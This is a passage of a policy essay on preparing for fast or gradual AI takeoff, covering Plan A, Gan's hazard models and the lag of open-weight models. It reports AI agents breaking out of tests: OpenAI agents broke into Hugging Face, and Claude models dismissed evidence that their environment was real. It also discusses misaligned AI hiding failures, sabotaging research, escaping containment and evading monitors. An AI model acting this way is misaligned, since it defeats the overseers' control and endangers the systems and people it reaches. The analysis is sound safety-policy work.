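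Cotra would much rather stretch the 12 months to ten years or more, and her plan would still be useful then, because it gives people something to do with the extra time. When interviewed, she expected AI to start beating top experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. The evidence from November 2026 suggests that this could happen years earlier, in which case some of the slow work may already be starting too late.

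### Forethought's projects

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* lists eight projects, several of which address gaps in Cotra's plan. One would improve AI at *macrostrategy*, or big-picture strategic and philosophical reasoning. Progress may be slow without deliberate work, because good examples are rare and correct answers are hard to establish. Forethought thinks that collecting training data, building tests and arranging access to future models could make AI useful for macrostrategy three to six months sooner.

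Another project is to make deals with AI models. A misaligned model that is too weak to take over might reveal its misalignment in return for a reward, but only if it believes people will keep their word. An organisation could start building that trust now by never lying to AI and honouring small deals. Forethought also proposes a coalition of AI researchers who would refuse to work for developers that cross agreed red lines. The coalition would need to form before AI can do the researchers' jobs, because they will then lose most of their bargaining power.

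The other five projects would evaluate the character of AI models, check models for sabotage and hidden loyalties, build tools for public reasoning, build tools for negotiation, and set up an institute for space governance. Forethought is much less confident about the institute, because space may become important only late in an intelligence explosion.

### Which preparations exist in December 2026

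Hobbhahn asked AI companies to publish their safety plans and to share them more fully with their staff. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* partly does this. The public version omits sensitive details, but all full-time employees can read the complete one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes rules for external review of the company's risk reports. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, so the company could drop them under pressure, which is what Cotra fears.

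Anthropic has also begun work on extreme security. One of its goals was to launch "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of protection. It had started two by April 2026 and then replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Finishing the projects will be harder than starting them, and may take longer than the time left before transformative AI.

Monitoring is further along. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposed making it a top priority to catch and correct misalignment in early AGI. The company now uses monitors that read a model's internal activity, although its researchers don't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. But the reasoning of the newest models is becoming harder to monitor, which is a setback for the first item on Hobbhahn's list. His plan relies more on containment in that case, but in July hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into another company's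 systems.

Readiness to use AI for safety research is uneven. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so AI labour is becoming available, but people still lack dependable ways to check its work. The letter from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies shows that awareness has grown. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data provides some of the early warning Cotra wanted, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

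Most of these examples come from one company, Anthropic. Clymer warned that thieves can steal AI from whichever leading developer has the weakest security, so Anthropic's security projects will do little to stop the spread of dangerous AI unless its competitors adopt the results.

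## Strategy for a fast takeoff

A company that has neglected these preparations can still make some of them after takeoff begins if takeoff lasts several years, but it mostly can't if takeoff lasts a year or less. The 18-month takeoff in Gan's models leaves almost as little time to react, because half of the progress comes in the last three months.

### What a fast takeoff rules out

People usually make a technology safe by fixing it after it fails. Suppose it takes three months to notice that an AI is misaligned, work out why and train a replacement. In the 18-month takeoff, developers could do this only once during the second half of the progress, compared with four times if the same curve took six years.

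Some failures may not show up at all, because a misaligned AI could hide them. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Developers should therefore decide beforehand what would make them stop. Lifland and colleagues suggest making contingency plans for events such as a training run producing a more capable model than expected, and naming someone with the power to withdraw a dangerous model.

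Older models also become less useful for checking newer ones. Developers can trust an older model partly because it is too weak to deceive them well. But on Gan's curve, a model trained nine months before the end of takeoff has made only 18% of the newest model's progress along the curve. If the curve took six years, the figure would be 57%. Lifland and colleagues propose letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would slow a fast takeoff more than a gradual one and delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or give its successors its own goals. Auditors would have to recognise when a model is doing AI research, so governments and companies need to choose auditors and agree on their access in advance.

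In a fast takeoff, governments would have no time to pass new laws, so they would have to use existing laws and emergency powers. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order a pause today with almost no preparation, by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. More precise rules need practice, so they recommend a trial in which companies spend 5–20% of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. IFP, a US think tank, wants thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research, and incentives for companies that cross one to move resources elsewhere.

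In a fast takeoff, rivals can't keep up with the leader and could do little to restrain it afterwards, so any promise to share power has to come before the takeoff. The size of a country's lead also limits how long it can slow down alone. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at four to eight months, but they think China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

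A longer slowdown needs an agreement with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the technology for the two sides to monitor each other's data centres would take one or two years to get ready. If that work began only at the start of an 18-month takeoff, it could finish too late.

### Plan A

In July, the AI Futures Project published its preferred strategy, which is to prevent a fast takeoff. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction.

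The two governments don't trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. They take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. This is feasible because only a few companies can design or make such chips, and most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips. Companies must also publish their research, though not the weights of their best models.

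From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, then halt in the middle of the decade at about the level of top human experts. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten account and parts of the scenario, describes about ten years of work at this level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) has the halt last only five years, from 2035 to 2040. Kokotajlo would let the halt continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

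They stop there because people could probably still contain such an AI if it were misaligned. The data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the model did. These defences wouldn't contain a superintelligence. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do it in a few years.

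Alexander gives several reasons for not going slower:

- Agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the START treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades.
- A country could use the missing 1.5% of chips to build superintelligence in secret. The AI Futures Project thinks this would take more than a decade.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so people may eventually be able to train dangerous AI on computers too small for inspectors to find.
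- Waiting prolongs other dangers that AI could reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. (The scenario's main text leaves this reason out.)

*A short summary of AI 2040* also quotes the group's view that people should prefer a complete stop if they expect the agreement to last and doubt that more capable AI would help much with safety.

Something like Plan A has only an estimated 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Given those odds, most of the effort should go to preparations that work without an agreement.

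### If the agreement broke down

During the halt, companies would keep building data centres, adding computing power that AI developers could use if the halt ended. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson estimates that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement failed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without this growth could take two weeks (365/5² ≈ 15 days). If it failed in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day.

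Plan A's protection against this is *mutually assured compute destruction*. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each can destroy the other's if the agreement fails. Davidson doubts that either country would do so. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to provoke retaliation, but here the same fear would discourage a country from punishing the other for cheating. If it did, both would lose their data centres, and eventually their chip factories and robots too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that countries would hesitate to sign without a procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroys anything.

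Davidson tentatively prefers to begin by halting chip production while letting software improve slowly. The drawback is that scaling up computing power would probably produce AI whose reasoning is easier to read. But governments that begin this way can allow more chips later, whereas under Plan A they would struggle to get rid of extremely expensive data centres.

Gan's paper on agreements estimates how long a pause could last. As computing power grows, a country that cheats needs less time to catch up with the paused leader, so the other side has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating when the pause began, but less than six months if it started two years later. The pause could last 18.9 months before enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than one of the countries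 gains from cooperating. If both countries did an agreed amount of safety research, this limit would be 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months.

All these periods are much shorter than five years, but the comparison is unfair to Plan A because computing power grows faster in Gan's example. It grows fourfold a year there, while the figures Davidson cites imply growth of only about 1.6-fold a year during Plan A's halt. At that rate, the growth that takes 18.9 months in the example would take nearly five years. Although the example also depends on assumptions about what each country wants, it suggests that limiting new chips could do as much to preserve an agreement as better inspection could.

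### Gan's model of takeoff risk

Gan uses the same basic model in several papers from November 2026. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. *Capability*, F, again rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff. Safety research adds to *safety knowledge*, S, which reduces the *hazard*, λ, the monthly rate at which people permanently lose control of AI. If s is the share of computing power spent on safety,

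dS/dt = 0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a model of a given capability, and k is the danger of moving to a stronger one. H is the sum of λ over the whole takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's model, half of the computing power at full speed goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Takeoff then lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both of these figures from an example by Lifland and colleagues, so the model is useful for comparing policies but isn't evidence that takeoff is this dangerous. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. A year of safety research at the 5% share reduces all later hazard by 64%, so delay is very valuable in the model.

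*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies. If they race, takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all had to follow the pace that best served their joint interests, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. Making them all spend 25% of their computing power on safety, without slowing capability research to the joint pace, would reduce it only to 53.6%. A company that slows down alone also achieves much less than a joint slowdown, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

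By the same reasoning, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September. It provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Publishing every capability discovery immediately would work much better, because no company could get ahead. This supports Plan A's rule on open research, although real companies would publish late and keep some discoveries secret.

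A government could also limit risk directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting it to about 1% a month for each company, which they admit is enormously high. (US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.) Gan asks whether a government could promise a similar limit while keeping the delay within 12 months, so that a rival can't take the lead.

Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the acceptable level, so the company has to halve it 5.8 times. Even if all its computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available (the original 18 plus 12 months of delay).

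Gan proposes doing safety research first and then repeating the full-speed development path. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts 12 months late can follow that path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put much of the rest into safety. This works if safety research is at least about 70% as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can keep both promises. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government that made both promises would be taking a considerable risk.

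### Where to put a limited delay

If only a short delay is possible, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, usually recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. During the pause, researchers could study the real system and use its help, so he expects safety progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, the developer should base the length of the pause on the results, deploying sooner if the system passes and later if it keeps failing.

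Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that successful superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by preventing ageing. Launching immediately would then increase their life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone were just under 97%, because

(1 − 0.97) × 1,400 ≈ 40.

Waiting does harm on this view because people keep dying. In Bostrom's simplest model, about 2.5% of people die each year, so if the risk from AI is 20%, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces that risk by at least about 2 percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much smaller reduction, as long as it exceeded the risk of some other permanent catastrophe during that year. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work, so his paper gives people who hold it little reason to oppose a long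 halt.

His model also treats catastrophe as happening at launch, while in Gan's model the danger builds up throughout development. This difference strongly affects when to pause. With Gan's numbers, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The same pause halfway through the capability gain reduces it only to 67%, because the early hazard has already passed and a much more dangerous model is in use during the pause. For the later pause to do as well, safety research would have to be about four times as productive during it.

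That is plausible if AI can do much of the research by then and people can trust its work. Lifland and colleagues also think time is more valuable late in takeoff, but they would start slowing development aggressively around the Automated Coder milestone. This seems safer than waiting until a system is ready for release, since a misaligned AI might escape while the company is still testing it. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when they need to.

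### Whether real-world tests would limit the speed

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments. Intelligence helps it choose which ideas to test, but a chemical reaction or a trial of a new machine still takes time. Suppose a fraction r of the available ideas would work. An AI picks the best one with probability a and otherwise chooses at random, while a less intelligent researcher does the same with probability b. The AI then finds working ideas faster by a factor of

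(a + (1 − a)r) / (b + (1 − b)r).

With a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and r = 10%, the factor is 4.8, and it can never exceed a/b, which is 9 here. In Luuk's simulations, an AI that always chose the best idea needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI could invent powerful new physical technology in days. It is less relevant to takeoff as the AI Futures Project defines it. Luuk calls a takeoff fast only if it lasts between minutes and a couple of weeks, so a six-month takeoff could be consistent with his argument. He also accepts that progress can be much quicker when all the experiments run on computers, as they do in most AI research. Superintelligence might therefore arrive quickly but need months or years to develop new physical technologies.

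If so, planners should focus on limiting what AI can access. Luuk recommends restricting its access to dangerous knowledge and critical infrastructure, and requiring independent approval, physical keys or compulsory delays for the most consequential actions. When he added ten approval points to a simulation with fast digital tests, a superintelligent AI's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. These barriers have to be in place before takeoff, because nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence faster than it improved itself. They would also help if Luuk is wrong about speed, provided AI can't get around them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which is a good reason to have people give at least some of the approvals with physical keys instead of software.

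## Strategy for a gradual takeoff

If takeoff lasts several years, people can build many of these barriers after seeing what AI can do. Developers can replace a model that misbehaves, legislators can amend a rule that fails, and each generation of AI can help people prepare for the next. Older models can still check newer ones, and Forethought expects them to help train the newer models and repair the computer systems those newer models might attack.

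The extra time should help most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming. Forethought ranks catastrophes such as pandemics first, then concentration of power, damage to public reasoning, and the corruption of human values. Governments already want to prevent pandemics, but some people would gain from a concentration of power and could use the extra years to pursue it.

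### The case for resilience

The best-known strategy for a gradual takeoff comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. It may transform the world, but people and institutions will decide how. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to use them, and spreading them through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the transformation to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. They reject fast takeoff and expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work.

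To address catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means making society better at withstanding harm and recovering from it. The main alternative is *nonproliferation*, which means keeping dangerous AI in few hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint and fails if one dangerous model leaks, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

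Narayanan and Kapoor also explain that governments neglect resilience because building it mostly requires ordinary policymaking to work better, and because governments find it easier to justify intervening in a few AI companies than in society at large. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may later have to take extraordinary measures, which will be more burdensome and less effective.

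In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce STABL, a research organisation that will work on these problems. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They write that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central". They also criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials hold back new medicines more than drug discovery does, the next question is how to make trials faster.

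Much of this advice makes sense even for someone who expects superintelligence, because hospitals and power grids need protection either way. People disagree about whether resilience is enough. It works best against dangers that grow slowly enough for society to adapt, so relying on it depends on Narayanan and Kapoor being right that takeoff will be gradual.

### A slow economy and fast research

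The premise that the economy changes slowly has held up well in 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. At that rate, productivity takes 33 years to double, whereas the length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubles every 3.6 months.

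However, slow productivity growth is only weak evidence against a takeoff inside the AI companies. If AI research made up 0.1% of economic output, doubling it would raise total output by only 0.1%.

Kapoor and colleagues' rejection of fast takeoff looks weaker than it did in 2025, since METR now estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. They reply that most evidence of this kind comes from tasks with easily checked answers, and that AI is much worse at open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is a real limitation, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. But AI can speed up takeoff by running experiments for researchers who choose the questions, even if it can't write a good paper alone.

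The economy and AI research can move at very different speeds, so governments should match each policy to the evidence most relevant to it, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. They can base help for displaced workers on changes in employment and productivity, but they should base security measures on what AI can do. A government that waited for productivity to jump before protecting its power grid might start after takeoff was over.

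### The defenders' head start

A new capability usually appears first in a closed model, which its developer controls. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, reach the same level later. Before they do, defenders can use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards.

Defenders have only a short head start before open-weight models match closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Defenders actually had only 64 days, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had published the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out 175 days after the first closed model that was as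 good. Companies may also have had equally good private models earlier, but these would help defenders only if they could use them.

Other estimates of the overall gap are slightly longer. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average gap of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months when measured by the length of task that models can complete.

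In cybersecurity, defenders have more time. Lee and Barry (2026) base the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at 4–7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap had broadly held. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, so the head start was about five months. Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi's offensive abilities before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), but they evidently remained considerable.

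Suppose a software company needs four months to find and fix the weaknesses a new model could exploit and get the fixes to its customers. It would finish two or three months early if it had a head start of six or seven months, but about two months late if it had only 64 days.

The same number of months also covers a larger jump in ability when AI improves faster. If open-weight models are L months behind and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every d months, closed models can complete tasks

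2^(L/d)

times as long. Mozilla's figures, a 4.4-month lag and a 5.5-month doubling time, give a ratio of 1.74. If the doubling time were 3.6 months, the ratio would be 2.3. In a fast takeoff, defenders might have as many months as before but face a much bigger change at the end of them.

Getting security fixes to users can matter as much as writing them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Software companies should therefore use part of their head start to speed up the delivery of updates.

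Defenders also need access to the best models. In June the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argued that such a control mainly slows defenders, because sophisticated attackers had already learned to combine several weaker models. It is better to give defenders access first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai initially limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners.

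Resilience was tested in October, when researchers disclosed so many serious software flaws that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes more people and money going into repairs, and sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working. One of the flaws was in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Five days after the emergency fixes came out, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

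This is encouraging evidence for resilience, but only against one kind of harm. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine must first go through trials and manufacturing.

### Whether people acted on the warnings of 2026

A gradual takeoff is safer only if people learn from early failures. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered real computer systems during tests.

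Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th. According to the SANS Institute, OpenAI said five days later that its own agents were responsible and that it had been testing them with reduced safeguards. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving Claude models. Anthropic explained in its September assessment that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported a case at Meta in August, and The Indian Express reported one at Google in September.

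A company can discover or disclose an incident long after it happens, so these dates don't prove that the other companies ignored OpenAI's experience. Still, four leading developers all failed to keep their models inside a test, which is worrying. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that people could keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs, and they could still say that isolating a test properly is ordinary engineering. That answer is less reassuring about the models' recklessness, because better isolation would limit the damage without making the models less reckless.

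Hugging Face made the most concrete changes. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes replacing the affected credentials, tightening access to its computing clusters, and making sure that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face also reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said his company had been hiring people to work on cyber defence, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

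The incidents also influenced politics. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, names the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation as the triggers for September's debate about AI safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes how, over the summer, a bipartisan bill raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, scientists called for a new international body, and Dario Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside the leading companies.

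The measures that followed were milder. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open-weight models and decided against it.

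It therefore took about two and a half months to get from the first disclosure to a voluntary agreement, and it will take five and a half to reach the deadline for auditors. If a government began a response of this length halfway through Gan's 18-month takeoff, the auditors would arrive two and a half months after the takeoff ended. If the same curve took six years, they would arrive about half a year before the end, but the companies' promises would still not be legally binding.

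### Dangers of a slow course

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that human influence could disappear in small steps, without any AI seizing power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, companies and governments can prosper while giving less weight to what people want.

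Competition makes the process hard to stop. If AI makes better and faster decisions than human managers, a company that keeps its managers in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. The effects can also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to reverse the changes by voting. Every AI involved might be doing exactly what its owner asked, so tests for misalignment wouldn't reveal the problem.

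Even if AI did most of the work, people could all stay rich by owning the AI and taxing its profits. But ownership and taxes depend on laws, and a government that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to maintain laws that favour them. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful, and expect people to spend much of their working lives controlling AI. That depends on whether companies that supervise AI carefully can compete with those that don't. If they can't, governments would need to require supervision while most people still have economic power, so this problem isn't safe to postpone even in a gradual takeoff.

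A longer takeoff also means more years of competition. Axios reported that while some American companies were slowing releases because of security risks, Chinese companies were pressing on. A careful developer can tolerate being behind for a few months more easily than for several years.

Misuse would probably spread further too. Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence* describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored attackers had Claude do 80–90% of the work against roughly thirty targets. Anthropic could at least monitor its own model for misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks that evaluators gave it.

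If open-weight models stay four months behind the leader, they would have covered about 41% of the distance to superintelligence when the leader finished Gan's 18-month takeoff, and about 75% at the end of a six-year takeoff. Far more people could use AI that was close to superintelligence in the slower takeoff, although defenders would also have had more time and better AI.

War is another danger while the outcome remains open. Sinha recounts that President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins at "super intelligence" wins. A country that believes this and thinks it is losing has a reason to attack before the race is over, and a gradual takeoff gives it years to do so. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, and rejects the idea that great powers should enforce controls on AI by threatening to attack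 one another.

Forethought suggests that the yearly risk of war or an engineered pandemic may be unusually high until superintelligence can help prevent them. If that risk were 1% a year, it would add up to 1.5% over an 18-month takeoff and 5.9% over a six-year one. The longer takeoff would then have to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than about 4 percentage points to be safer overall. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff carries a 75% risk of AI takeover, as in Gan's example, should therefore prefer the longer one, but someone who puts that risk at 3% should not.

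## Timing laws and planning for sudden leaps in capability

A longer takeoff helps only if governments use the extra time. It can be years before a new law takes effect. Officials can use existing powers within days, but few of those powers suit AI. Governments therefore need to start work on new laws early and plan for a leap in capability that comes before those laws are ready.

### Whether timelines should change policy

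In late 2022, the AI governance researcher Siméon Campos argued that the right strategy depends on whether AGI arrives before or after 2030. If it came before, he expected one of fewer than 15 existing companies to build it, using chips from a concentrated supply chain. Advocates would have little time to win over the public and then the politicians, so he gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect. He advised people who expected AGI before 2030 to focus directly on the companies, recruit senior researchers, and fund promising projects without waiting for ideal founders. If AGI came later, more companies and some governments would be trying to build it, and China would be more likely to lead. Recruiting students, building a safety community in China, and working with governments would then be more useful.

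Campos was answering Miles Brundage, a policy researcher then at OpenAI, who thought the correct actions were mostly the same on any timeline. Many policies fit that description. In *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) lists some that he calls "no regret" actions, including outside testing of AI models, better monitoring of AI's economic effects, and stronger security at the leading companies. Clark had until then advocated only policies of this kind, and he worried about betting on policies that would help only if AI came soon.

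Brundage later decided that timelines matter for a different reason: most policymakers won't act unless they think the situation is urgent. In *Time's Up for AI Policy* (December 2024), he told people to improve AI governance within months instead of planning to have an impact in several years. He wanted comprehensive AI regulation in the US by the end of 2025, a deadline that Congress missed.

Events have partly supported Campos. Companies that were already in the race still lead it, and no government has done what he counted as strong policy, such as making companies isolate their best models during training. But he expected governments to act mainly through slow legislation, and in June 2026 the US government took two leading models off the market in one evening. Companies also rarely adopt expensive safeguards unless a government requires them to, so it is hard to change what companies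 do while ignoring governments.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a policy that would help on any timeline can still take effect too late on a short one. For example, engineers have to develop safety features for AI chips, governments have to require them, and the new chips then need several years to replace the old ones. These features are therefore a good choice for someone who expects transformative AI in 2040, but a poor one for someone who expects it in 2028. Secure data centres are worth having in both cases, but someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 has to start with them.

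### From bill to binding duty

The table shows how long four recent laws took, from when the bill was introduced to when its first duties applied to developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Bill introduced | Signed or adopted | First duties | Time from bill to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
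| Illinois's SB 315 | By early 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | About 1 year, or 2 for audits |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | August 2025 | 51 months |

Even the fastest of these took longer than the table suggests. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Counting from that bill's introduction, California took almost two years. In the EU, the Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law.

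If Congress took up a bill when it meets in January 2027 and moved at California's pace, the bill would bind companies in January 2028. At New York's pace it would bind them in November 2028, and at the EU's pace in spring 2031. Under the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, even California's pace could easily be too slow.

Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents can start quickly, because the leading companies already do much of this. Audits take longer, because somebody has to set standards and train auditors. SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, and they begin about 18 months after the governor signed it. METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. Based on a horizon of 27 hours in November, it would rise from about 12 hours at the signing (a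 day and a half of skilled work) to about 400 hours when audits begin (ten weeks). The first auditors may therefore be examining AI far more capable than the AI that existed when legislators wrote the rules.

A law can allow for sudden leaps in capability by using definitions that can change. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a fixed number that will become a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, but the Commission can change it without a new law. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses a definition tied to the frontier, which covers any model at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day.

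### Acting early with poor knowledge

Waiting gives legislators a better idea of what they are regulating. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei connects this to the *Collingridge dilemma*, the problem that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic feared that AI could one day help people make biological weapons or could act dangerously on its own, but it didn't know what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which could supply evidence for stricter rules later.

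By June 2026, Amodei thought that the evidence had arrived and that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. He proposed to regulate powerful models like aircraft. Independent testers would check each one for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. (Anthropic would have to follow these rules too, but it could afford them more easily than a smaller competitor.)

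A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let a be the chance that a law written now addresses the danger that turns out to matter, and b the chance for a law written w years later. Let h be the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. If a law helps only when it is in force beforehand, and nobody can amend it, waiting is better when

b × (1 − h)^w > a.

On Ord's forecast, the annual chance of arrival, h, is about 4.4%, so waiting two years is worthwhile if it makes the law at least 1.1 times as likely to be well aimed. On the forecast Kokotajlo held earlier this year, h is about 14%, and the law would have to be about 1.35 times as likely to be well aimed. If the chance of arrival during the next year were 35–65%, in line with the AI Futures Project's range, waiting just one year would require a factor between 1.5 and 2.9. Legislators currently learn a lot in a year, but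 probably not enough to improve a law's chances by that much.

Legislators can amend laws, which favours starting early. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The example also counts against haste, because the law would have lacked those rules if the EU had finished it in 18 months. Amending a law once it is in force can be slow, so it helps if an agency can update the technical details.

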